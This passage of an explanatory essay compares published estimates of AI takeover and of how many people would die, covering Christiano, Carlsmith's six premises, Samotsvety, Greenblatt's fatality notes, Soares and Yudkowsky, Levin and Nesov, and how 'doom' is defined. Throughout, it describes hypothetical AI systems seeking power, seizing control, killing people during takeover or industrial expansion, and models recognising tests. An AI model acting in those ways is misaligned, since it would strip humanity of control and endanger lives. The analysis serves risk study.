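The 54% includes futures that would be awful for a very long time but not irreversible, so it is not the probability that things go well. A commenter on a diagram of these numbers imagined one such future, in which an immortal dictator rules for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance.

When a reader asked what "dying" meant, Christiano said that by "most" he meant more than 50% of humans. He added that his probability of most humans dying was fairly close to his estimate of the expected share of humans killed. He also admitted that he had been somewhat imprecise about the 9%. He had estimated it as the chance that most humans die without a takeover, but called it an extinction probability when he included it in the 46%. If a war killed 60% of people but the survivors could rebuild everything, it would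 count toward the 20% but not the 46%.

### What are the chances of mass death if AI takes over?

Dividing 11% by 22% suggests that a takeover has a 50% chance of killing most people. This is only approximate, partly because, as one commenter pointed out, the 11% leaves out deaths more than ten years after powerful AI arrives. If there were also a 3% chance that a takeover killed most people later than that, the answer would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%. Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, but a system that took over in the ninth year might not kill anyone until the twelfth.

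The 50% estimate therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a takeover eventually kills most people, and at most a 50% chance that it kills everyone within the ten years, because some disasters that kill more than half of humanity would leave survivors.

The inputs are also very rough. Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Moving the 11% and the 22% by three points each could put the ratio anywhere from 32% to 74%. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems was closely related to his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate. He said he had only "thought about it a bit in passing" when it came to the other questions, including how many people would die.

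Another participant in the discussion gave a 24% chance of takeover and a 31% chance of doom, which included takeover and catastrophic misuse. They thought many humans would live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers, and so put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. The result is close to Christiano's, but the participant did not take the similarity as confirmation and guessed that it mostly reflected how little information such numbers contain.

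Even a reader who knew the subject well could mistake one of Christiano's events for another. One such reader gave 80–90% for the event that Christiano put at 46%, and had assumed Christiano's figure was closer to 20%. The reader also wondered what to call the event, since in Christiano's view slightly more than half of the 46% involves no AI takeover.

### How the press reported Christiano's views

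Christiano wrote the post largely because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. On the technology podcast *Bankless*, he had given "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level, and a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The two estimates are consistent because doom includes such a takeover. The first estimate resembles the 46% in his post, which covers every kind of irreversible damage. The second is nearer to the 11% for mass death through takeover, although its upper end matches the 20% for mass death from any cause.

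Journalists chose different numbers for their headlines. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the chance at 50% and opened with a warning that AI could lead to the doom of humankind. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used only the top of the lower range. Most of the gap between the two figures consists of futures that most people survive, but someone who saw only the headlines might think that Christiano had changed his mind or that a journalist had misquoted him.

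Bove (2023), *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, had a more accurate headline because it mentioned both the takeover and the deaths. Bove and Al-Sibai each quoted both estimates, but neither explained how a 50% chance of doom could be consistent with a 10–20% chance of a takeover that kills many or most people. Bove's article came out on 3 May, after Christiano published his breakdown, but still relied on the podcast.

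Christiano again separated AI takeover from human death in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. According to Axios, he wrote that he expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if this happens. He gave no percentage for either event. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The headline calls this an extinction warning, but in the words Semafor quotes, he did not say he was sure that people would die or that nobody would survive.

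It is hard to tell how much more pessimistic he had become. His 22% from 2023 already allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. In the comments on that post, he put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody made any such effort, and the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90% if nobody ever did. These higher numbers are the better comparison for the 2026 statement, which is also conditional on insufficient alignment. His concern about the very near term seems to be the clearer change.

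### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecast of takeover can also leave out death. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The route involves AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. He gives each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so their product is the probability that all six are true.

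| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
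| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 14% that Hadshar listed beside the tournament forecasts is the product of Carlsmith's first four premises. The fourth premise requires $1 trillion in damage, which Carlsmith compares to the damage from about six Hurricane Katrinas. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. AI systems could therefore meet the fourth premise by wrecking financial markets or infrastructure, without killing many people or taking over the world.

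The fifth premise accounts for nearly all of the drop from 14% to 5%. Carlsmith thinks the situation would look dire after a trillion dollars of damage, but governments and companies might still contain the systems responsible. Accidents on that scale could lead to new laws, product recalls or even a worldwide ban. People might also end up sharing power with misaligned AI systems that they could not remove. He doubts this arrangement would be stable, but it would not satisfy the fifth premise while people kept some of their power.

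The sixth premise reduces the total only from 5.4% to 5.1%. It is a judgement about value, and Carlsmith says he has not thought about it very much. He follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and leaves 5% for the possibility that AI systems would make good use of the power they took. Someone who agreed with all his forecasts but gave this premise 50% would get a total of 2.7%.

None of the six premises requires anyone to die. The 5.4% includes cases where AI systems kill everyone while seeking power, since that would disempower humanity. But Carlsmith notes that an AI system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Developers might train a system never to harm people directly and still fail to stop it from seeking power in other ways.

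To calculate the probability of mass death, a reader has to supply a seventh number, the chance that most people die given disempowerment. Carlsmith's 5% is compatible with a chance of 10%, which would make the probability of mass death by this route about 0.5%, and with a chance of 90%, which would make it 4.9%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. His note on the revision gives no new probabilities for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. The 14% for damaging power-seeking predates the revision, so comparing it with the new total doesn't show that he expects most such power-seeking to end in disempowerment.

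His original total also varied, from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. To check whether using six premises had made the total too low, he regrouped the argument into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not consider this a strong test, since he was already used to thinking about the six. He also treated the total as a lower bound for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

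### Forecasts that stop at takeover

Samotsvety (2022), a group that chose its members mainly for their strong track records, forecast a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe happened before APS systems arrived. Eleven members gave probabilities, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The combined answer was 14% among the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining.

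The forecasters' 25% is not independent of Carlsmith's estimate, because most of them had read at least part of his report and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks. The 25% also has a deadline 30 years later than his and assumes no earlier catastrophe, so some of the gap between it and his 5.4% for disempowerment would exist even if he and the forecasters agreed about AI.

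Samotsvety separately gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, including catastrophes without a takeover, if someone develops AGI by 2070. The 25% forecast does not assume AGI by 2070, so subtracting it from 38% would not give the probability of a catastrophe without a takeover. Neither forecast includes an estimate of how many people would die.

A reader of the 2022 tournament results asked how Samotsvety's 25% for AI takeover could be reconciled with the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI disaster by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The reply was that the events were hard to compare, but such a large gap suggested a real disagreement. This seems right. Ignoring the difference in conditions, someone could hold both views only if they thought that more than 90% of takeovers would not involve such a disaster. That view is possible, but it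 is far more optimistic about survival than Christiano's.

### How much room do forecasters leave for survivors?

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said on *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12% and that the chance of extinction by 2050 was 9% or more. If every such extinction counts as doom, extinction by 2050 makes up at least 75% (9 ÷ 12) of his p(doom). That leaves at most 3 percentage points for every other kind of doom, including AI rule over a living population, permanent dystopia and extinction after 2050.

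A LessWrong user objected that this gave far too little probability to doom that people survive. The user put p(doom) at 60%, much higher than Buterin did, but put extinction by 2050 at 10%, about the same as he did. They suspected that Buterin would raise his p(doom) and keep his extinction figure if he thought about it more.

To support this, the user divided Christiano's 20% for most humans dying by his 46% for a damaged future, which gives a 43% chance that most humans die if the future is damaged. They then guessed that fewer than 70% of the disasters that kill most people would kill everyone, so the chance of extinction given doom is below about 30%. That chance could be even lower if powerful AI arrives late. If AI built in 2045 killed everyone in 2054, the deaths would fall within Christiano's ten years but after Buterin's deadline.

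The objection is strong if Buterin used "doom" as broadly as Christiano did for his 46% estimate. But if Buterin mainly meant death, he left little room for survivors because of his definition, and he may not have a view about what AI systems would do to people. The comparison would also be less stark if he meant only takeover, since Christiano's ratio for takeover is about 50%.

A forecast posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 is far more optimistic about survival. It gives a 9% chance that an unaligned AI controls the world at the end of 2100, and a 1% chance that such an AI has driven humans extinct. The items in the forecast add up to 100%, so these two outcomes are separate, and some humans are alive in all of the 9%. One reader mistook the 1% for part of the 9% and asked what was happening in the other 8%.

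The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Who | Broader event | Deaths | Chance of those deaths, given the broader event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover, 22% | most people die from it within ten years of powerful AI, 11% | about 50% |
| Buterin | doom, 12% | extinction by 2050, at least 9% | at least 75% |
| Buterin's critic on LessWrong | doom, 60% | extinction by 2050, 10% | 17% |
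| Effective Altruism Forum forecaster | unaligned AI takes control or kills everyone by 2100, 10% | extinction, 1% | 10% |

Estimates that separate AI takeover from human death are still uncommon. A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 2.6% chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" and about an 8% chance that AI helps cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The critic has also called the 2.6% a credence in extinction, so readers can't tell how much of it, if any, covers futures with survivors.

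Comparing only probabilities of takeover can leave out a larger disagreement about how many people would die. Christiano's probability of takeover is about twice the Effective Altruism Forum forecaster's, but his probability of mass death from it is 11 times the forecaster's probability of extinction. The second gap is larger partly because Christiano counts any takeover that kills more than half of humanity. Much of the rest probably comes from different beliefs about how an AI in control would treat people.

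## If AI took over, how many people would die?

Christiano's figures imply that about half of AI takeovers would kill most people, but they don't show how. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers the causes one at a time. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. The 50% is an average over all the ways a takeover could go, weighted by their likelihood. An even chance of everyone dying or nobody dying would give the same average, so the figure doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably survive.

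Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. His percentages are individual judgements, as are those of the people who disagree with him.

### What Greenblatt counts as death

Greenblatt uses "takeover" in the usual sense, but he excludes cases where another human group controls the AI systems, or where the systems gain power from people through deals the systems largely honour. Some of Carlsmith's peaceful routes to power may therefore not count as takeover under Greenblatt's definition.

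His definition of death is broader than the ordinary one. It includes changing someone without their informed consent, if they would consider the change as bad as dying or it made them an extremely different person. If an AI rewired everyone's brain so that they approved of it, he would count them all as dead. He also counts uploading (scanning a brain and running it as a digital mind) as death, unless the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

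Greenblatt defines extinction as every human being dead, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. This is stricter than the definition in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which allowed humanity to be "extinct" with a few thousand people left. But it also includes cases the tournament would have missed, such as a population that dwindles for 250 years before the last person dies. Greenblatt does not count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

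### Three causes of death

An AI might kill people in order to take over. Greenblatt thinks this is more likely if the AI is fairly weak, because a system with an overwhelming advantage could take power without a massacre. A weaker one might also kill most people afterwards to protect its partly secured position, and failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could add to the deaths. But an AI that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to hold back. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Both figures assume that industrial expansion, his second cause, does not wipe out humanity.

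Greenblatt was partly persuaded by the observation that human coups usually kill a small share of a country's people. In the LessWrong comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and may fear sanctions, while an AI might not care about either. Greenblatt replied that an AI could still do better by building up power slowly, since early killing would provoke a stronger response. Another reader suggested that an AI might trick governments into a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards with robots. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than 25% of people.

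Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate. AI systems in control of the world might build factories, power plants and computers so quickly that they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for energy and materials. He believes this would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to keep people alive. He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people at 25%, which includes a 15% chance of extinction. He expects it to kill about 30% of people on average.

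Finally, an AI might want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing. People feature heavily in its training, so it might end up with strange preferences about them. It might also harm them to carry out a threat against someone else who cares about them. Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on aims less specific than the condition of people alive today. He gives this cause an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

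These figures roughly reproduce his total. If the three causes are independent, the chance that none of them leads to extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of extinction, close to the 25% he gives. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of takeovers, which contributes 0.75 × 35%, or 26 percentage points. Adding the 25 points from extinction gives 51%, which he rounds to 50%.

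### How little kindness would be enough?

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion would be much higher if an AI had to give up a lot to spare people. He thinks keeping them alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach, so an AI that aimed to spread through the universe would lose some resources by waiting. But this happens over billions of years, and Greenblatt estimates the loss from the delay at well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually use.

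An AI could also save people without saving the planet. It could move everyone into shelters and then boil the oceans, which would use fewer resources than preserving Earth. Keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth of its resources.

An AI willing to use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive could therefore spare everyone. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to do so, either because it cared slightly about people or because someone else would reward it for keeping them alive. He allows a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, so the chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. He raises this to about 75% because some AI systems might care about people a lot, and others might not want to expand quickly.

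He gives three reasons why a small motive might fail:

- The AI might be impatient. If a month's delay cost it more than a millionth of everything it valued, a tiny concern for people would not outweigh the delay. Most impatient AI systems would have less to gain from a takeover, though, and would be more open to deals with people.
- Several AI systems might be racing each other. If they could not agree to slow down together, one that paused to protect people might lose a large share of the available resources to its rivals.
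- The AI might never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on cheap, very low priorities that have nothing to do with their main work, and an AI might be too.

A small motive to save humanity would also do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to save humanity might still release a pandemic if this improved its chances of winning.

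### Why others expect everyone to die

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more pessimistic in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that an AI "truly indifferent" to humans and other sentient life could mine asteroids and also burn Earth's plants and animals for energy. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, since they might build another superintelligence that could compete with it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

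He thinks trade would not save people either, because an AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Horse numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car, and the remaining horses are alive mainly because some people like them.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that a completely indifferent AI with all the power would kill everyone, but they disagree about whether it would be completely indifferent. Soares thinks that making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Yudkowsky made the same point in a follow-up to his *Bankless* interview. According to the transcript, he agreed that a tiny amount of care would be enough to spare humanity, but compared getting it to writing a computer system that is occasionally Windows 11, which would still require writing all of Windows 11.

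The two sides even roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap in the solar collectors for Earth's sunlight would lose an AI 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the solar energy it could collect, a little under half a billionth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't pay unless he wanted to. The analogy works against the people Yudkowsky was answering, who think that Earth is safe because the solar system is big, but it doesn't show that an AI wouldn't want to leave the gap.

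Yudkowsky and Soares address that question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want" and would interact with all the others. If people who want to preserve nature had the technology, they might still remove the parasites that cause agonising deaths, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people in a similar way. It might also grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or decide that nematodes, the most numerous animals, are people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and they expect rushed developers to miss it.

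This is a good argument that a slightly kind AI might not give people a good future, but a weaker one that everyone would die, because people survive in several of the examples. In one, the AI governs humanity for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s. In another, it digitises everyone's brains and leaves them in a simulation where a few become permanent dictators. Greenblatt would count the first as survival, and the second as death only for people who would object to the upload on reflection.

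Soares is also less certain than the book's title suggests. In the comments on his 2023 post, he said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he expected any plausible continuation to involve something he would call death, and he would not count being replaced by an AI's improved copy of humanity as survival.

### Christiano's reply to Soares

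Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, but that the probability was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He also complained that Soares had not explained why it was 50% rather than 1%. In his view, killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain.

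Christiano thought such preferences were plausible because people have so many of them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers or honouring gods they don't believe in. He knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that made complete indifference nearly certain.

He was more worried about war between AI systems. A few days' head start would hardly matter to AI systems as a whole, but it could decide which of them wins, so each might seize resources that people need. Weak AI systems might also kill people to carry out threats or because they had no other way to protect themselves. Soares, by contrast, expected one AI to gain such a large advantage that any fight over resources would be short.

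This disagreement affects what might save people, as well as how many would die. If Christiano is right, people could die even if most AI systems would prefer to spare them, because any system that slowed down to do so would fall behind its competitors. A treaty among AI systems might then save more lives than making an AI slightly kinder. In Soares's scenario, a single AI has no competitors, so people's survival depends almost entirely on its goals.

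### Would a takeover stop halfway?

In 2026 Levin, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, argued that a takeover would probably kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, which would stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. In Levin's view, billions could die as a side effect while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to take power without bloodshed, but too little to avoid killing billions afterwards.

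Levin also expects human defences to hold for a while and then collapse, after which deaths could rise very quickly. Armies can protect civilians until the enemy defeats them, and hospitals can keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds. Levin compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most of these accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

The comparison is loose, as Levin says, and other disasters, such as the Black Death, have stopped partway. But the point about resistance is a serious problem for any scenario in which people watch an AI destroy their habitat and do nothing. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against future galaxies, since today's systems often misbehave after adopting a hallucinatory or malicious persona. If so, the fact that sparing people would take few resources protects them less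 than Greenblatt thinks.

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Levin's expected death toll given a takeover is about 89% of all people.

That last figure depends heavily on which futures count as takeovers. It fits a 37% chance of takeover (29% plus the middle group's 8%) if, on average, half the population dies in the middle group, because (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89%. This assumes that none of the remaining 63% involves a takeover. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers in which hardly anyone died, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. Even if Levin is right that few takeovers would stop halfway, that doesn't show how many would kill almost everyone and how many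 almost nobody.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The closest available number for Yudkowsky and Soares's view comes from MIRI, which says its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. This estimate is not conditional on takeover, but if all of that extinction would come through a takeover, the chance of extinction given takeover must be at least as high. The table uses that inference. The extinction figure for Levin is 29 ÷ 37.

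| Who | Extinction, given takeover | Deaths, given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | about 25% | about 50% of people in expectation |
| Christiano, 2023 | not stated | about a 50% chance that billions die |
| Levin, 2026 | about 78%, including cases with a tiny remnant | about 89% of people in expectation |
| MIRI's research leadership | more than 90%, without an aggressive policy response | more than 90% of people in expectation |

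Much of the gap between Greenblatt and MIRI comes from one input, the 85% chance that an AI would have some motive to spare people. One reader of his notes accepted the argument's structure but put that chance no higher than 10–15%. With 12% in place of 85%, the chance that a small motive exists and works is 0.12 × 0.8, or about 10%. Industrial expansion alone would then kill most people in roughly 90% of takeovers.

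Greenblatt's 85% depends on what he means by caring a little. Another commenter pointed out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer that humanity live but want an extra galaxy more, and even a billionth of the reachable universe could contain whole galaxies. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to set aside a billionth of its resources however much it had. He said people often care about others in this way, and few would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter thought this was a human quirk that a superintelligence was unlikely to share.

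The other argument for the 85% is that an AI might keep humans alive in order to trade with distant agents. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having done so. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. The partner could be an alien civilisation beyond reach, or humans in a parallel branch of the universe who kept control of their own AI.

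In the comments, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at 35% and the chance that trade would give it enough incentive at 75%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 84%, close to his original 85%. But the 75% applies only if the AI takes acausal trade seriously and nobody offers it more for a different outcome. Greenblatt also agreed that the two chances are correlated, because both depend partly on how common kindness is among intelligent beings. Both points suggest that 84% is too high.

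Without trade, a 35% chance that the AI cares slightly about people and a 20% chance that this fails to save them would leave only a 28% chance that they survive industrial expansion. Industrial expansion alone would then kill most people in about 72% of takeovers. Greenblatt's relatively hopeful total therefore depends largely on trade with buyers whom nobody has observed.

Even if those buyers exist, they might not want what people want. Some might prefer frozen brain scans to a living population, or want people for a zoo. An AI that didn't yet know who was bidding might store everyone's scans so that it could serve any of them later, and Greenblatt would count people as dead if nobody ever ran the scans. He replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death. That is plausible if the buyers care about human beings, but less so if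 they are only curious about them.

### Why no experiment has settled it

Today's language models usually sound as if they care about people, and a reader asked Soares why this wasn't evidence against his view. He replied that a model's ability to predict what a caring person would say shows little about whether the process producing the words cares. The reader objected that developers now train models to favour some behaviour over others, so the models do more than predict text. Both points are reasonable, but neither gives a probability that an AI with total power would spare people.

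Researchers cannot run that test. They can give a model small choices between its goal and someone's welfare, but the model may recognise the test or repeat what its training rewarded. A preference worth a billionth of an AI's resources would also be hard to detect in ordinary behaviour, and might not survive once the AI became more capable and revised its aims. Trade with aliens is even harder to measure. Past coups offer some evidence about how many people die during a seizure of power, but humans led all of them.

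Few people have tried to produce better estimates, partly because Greenblatt, Christiano and Soares all think the exact death rate matters little to their priorities. Soares, like Christiano, said in 2023 that he hadn't thought much about the question.

Greenblatt's estimates have changed considerably. In the thread below *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction 33% likely. He later lowered the chance of more than 99% dying to 20%, so extinction could be at most 20% likely. After publishing his 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic about industrial expansion, raising its chance of killing most people from 25% to 35% and its chance of causing something like extinction from 15% to 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance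 of extinction would be about 32%, close to his original 33%.

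## Does a future in which people live under AI rule count as doom?

Even on Greenblatt's more pessimistic revised figures, humanity would survive about two-thirds of AI takeovers. Two people could agree completely on what life would be like after such a takeover and still disagree about whether to call it doom.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed 11 scenarios, from a suffering catastrophe down to a world in which everyone gets richer but inequality grows, and asked readers for the mildest one they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. The sample is tiny and self-selected. But readers of that forum are more likely than most people to know Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, and most respondents still reserved "doom" for something worse.

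### The case for counting it

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that survival without power is a likely result if companies carry on as they are and build AGI soon. He expects AI systems trained on human writing to care about people at least slightly. Most humans would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took little effort and carried no risk, and AI systems might treat humanity the same way. He also doesn't expect them to be cruel. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people get something useful out of them, whereas a superintelligence would have no use for people.

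In Nesov's view, people would lose almost all of the universe they could otherwise reach. He estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and AI systems might leave humanity one star. Without more matter and computing power, nobody, including people who stayed at home, could ever grow to match the AI systems in charge. Nesov thinks humanity could keep far more by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, until it knew how to build superintelligence safely.

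People under AI rule would also live at the AI systems' discretion. A commenter on Nesov's essay called the arrangement very fragile, because AI systems that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and ones that valued people slightly more would share power. Nesov believes that competent AI systems could stop their own values from drifting, so a small amount of care might last indefinitely. Even if he is right, people would have no way to make the AI systems keep caring. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security forces, and those humans can refuse orders or join a coup. AI rulers with robot police would not depend on humans in this way.

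### The case against

Most people judge a future by comparing it with the present. A commenter on Nesov's *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025) found it absurd to put the loss of galaxies that nobody owns in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. People call a war "existential" for a country if it could destroy the country, not if it could limit its growth. Another commenter thought the meaning of p(doom) had shifted as the field grew, because early researchers cared about the distant future almost as much as the present, while many who joined after ChatGPT did not and used the term for more immediate threats.

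Nesov replied that humanity is the only known intelligent species in a position to claim those galaxies, so handing them to AI systems would be a real loss. Another objection in the same discussion is harder to answer. If people decided that settling other galaxies was too expensive and flourished on Earth instead, it would be odd to call them doomed, even though they would have no more of the universe than Nesov's survivors. The important difference between the two futures, if there is one, is probably that people chose one of them. Loss of control is therefore a stronger reason than loss of galaxies to count outcomes that people survive as doom.

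If a 50% chance of doom includes comfortable survival, it also hides what many people probably most want to know, which is how likely they and their children are to be killed. Nesov partly agrees. In *Levels of Doom* (2025), he separates extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", a good future in which people who want to can become as capable as AI systems. He thinks that campaigns against AI killing everyone should stay focused on killing, because some people don't consider disempowerment bad, and some don't think it can be avoided even in a good future. Many people already feel that they have little power and are still fine.

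Others think that a future led by AI could be good. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence in the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret. One reader of Nesov's work thought AI systems would probably be better stewards of the universe than people. That reader worried about doom but, to a first approximation, not about existential risk.

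The comparison with aristocrats has weaknesses. Aristocrats' children could become factory owners, but under AI rule people might have no way to join the group that replaced them. The decline of the aristocracy also seems good mainly because millions of other people gained from it. In the future Barnett describes, many of the gains would go to AI systems, so his argument is much weaker if those systems have no experiences that matter morally. He disputes whether disempowerment is bad, not whether it will happen, which is a good reason to report it separately from death.

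### Four hard cases

The table shows how two common meanings of "doom" classify four futures. Each classification has awkward consequences.

| Future | Doom means most people die | Doom means people permanently lose control |
|---|---|---|
| People keep Earth but nothing beyond it | no | yes |
| AI systems keep 1,000 people captive and everyone else dies | yes | yes |
| People lose control gradually and nobody seizes power | no, unless most people later die as a result | yes, if people can't reverse it |
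| AI systems rule for 50 years, then people regain power | only if most people die | no |

#### People keep Earth

Anyone who calls life under AI rule doom has to explain what is so bad about it if everyone on Earth lives better than people do now. Appealing to lost potential may not be enough, because Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, which can include AI systems. One of Nesov's commenters argued that AI systems that left the Solar System to people could not have completely alien values, so they might also do worthwhile things elsewhere. The commenter concluded that the outcome need not be an existential catastrophe.

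People who don't call this future doom have to decide whether they care what happens beyond Earth. The same commenter guessed that most of them would change their minds if AI systems turned the rest of the universe into paperclips. People who hold this view also have to say why they trust the AI systems to leave Earth alone for good.

#### A small captive population

One scenario in the Effective Altruism Forum poll has an AI keep about 1,000 people alive in a space station forever. Almost anyone would call this doom, but perhaps only because about 8 billion others have died. If the AI instead moved everyone, unharmed, into comfortable enclosures that they could never leave, people who define doom by deaths would have to say that this isn't doom.

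People who define doom as loss of control have the opposite difficulty. An Earth that nobody may leave is also an enclosure. If they think the space station is much worse, they must be judging how people live as well as who is in charge. They then need to say how large or pleasant an enclosure has to be before it stops being doom.

A commenter on *Levels of Doom* remembered an even more awkward example from an old set of polls. Everyone now alive lives happily and dies of old age, but no more babies are born, so humanity goes extinct without the AI killing anyone. Nesov describes the opposite case, in which humanity has a future that includes nobody alive today, because a stingy superintelligence lets everyone die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

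One reader of the poll dismissed most scenarios with survivors as unstable, arguing that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead". The reply was that the question was about what counts as doom, not what is likely. That is correct, but the objection still matters to anyone estimating how long captives would survive.

#### No moment of takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, which people fund mostly from their work, is about 70%. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers to obey them. If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to companies that didn't. Governments that relied on revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters,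 as some oil-rich states do now.

Solving the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If a government paid everyone an income after they lost their jobs, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This could happen even if no AI system plotted against anyone and each did exactly what its user asked.

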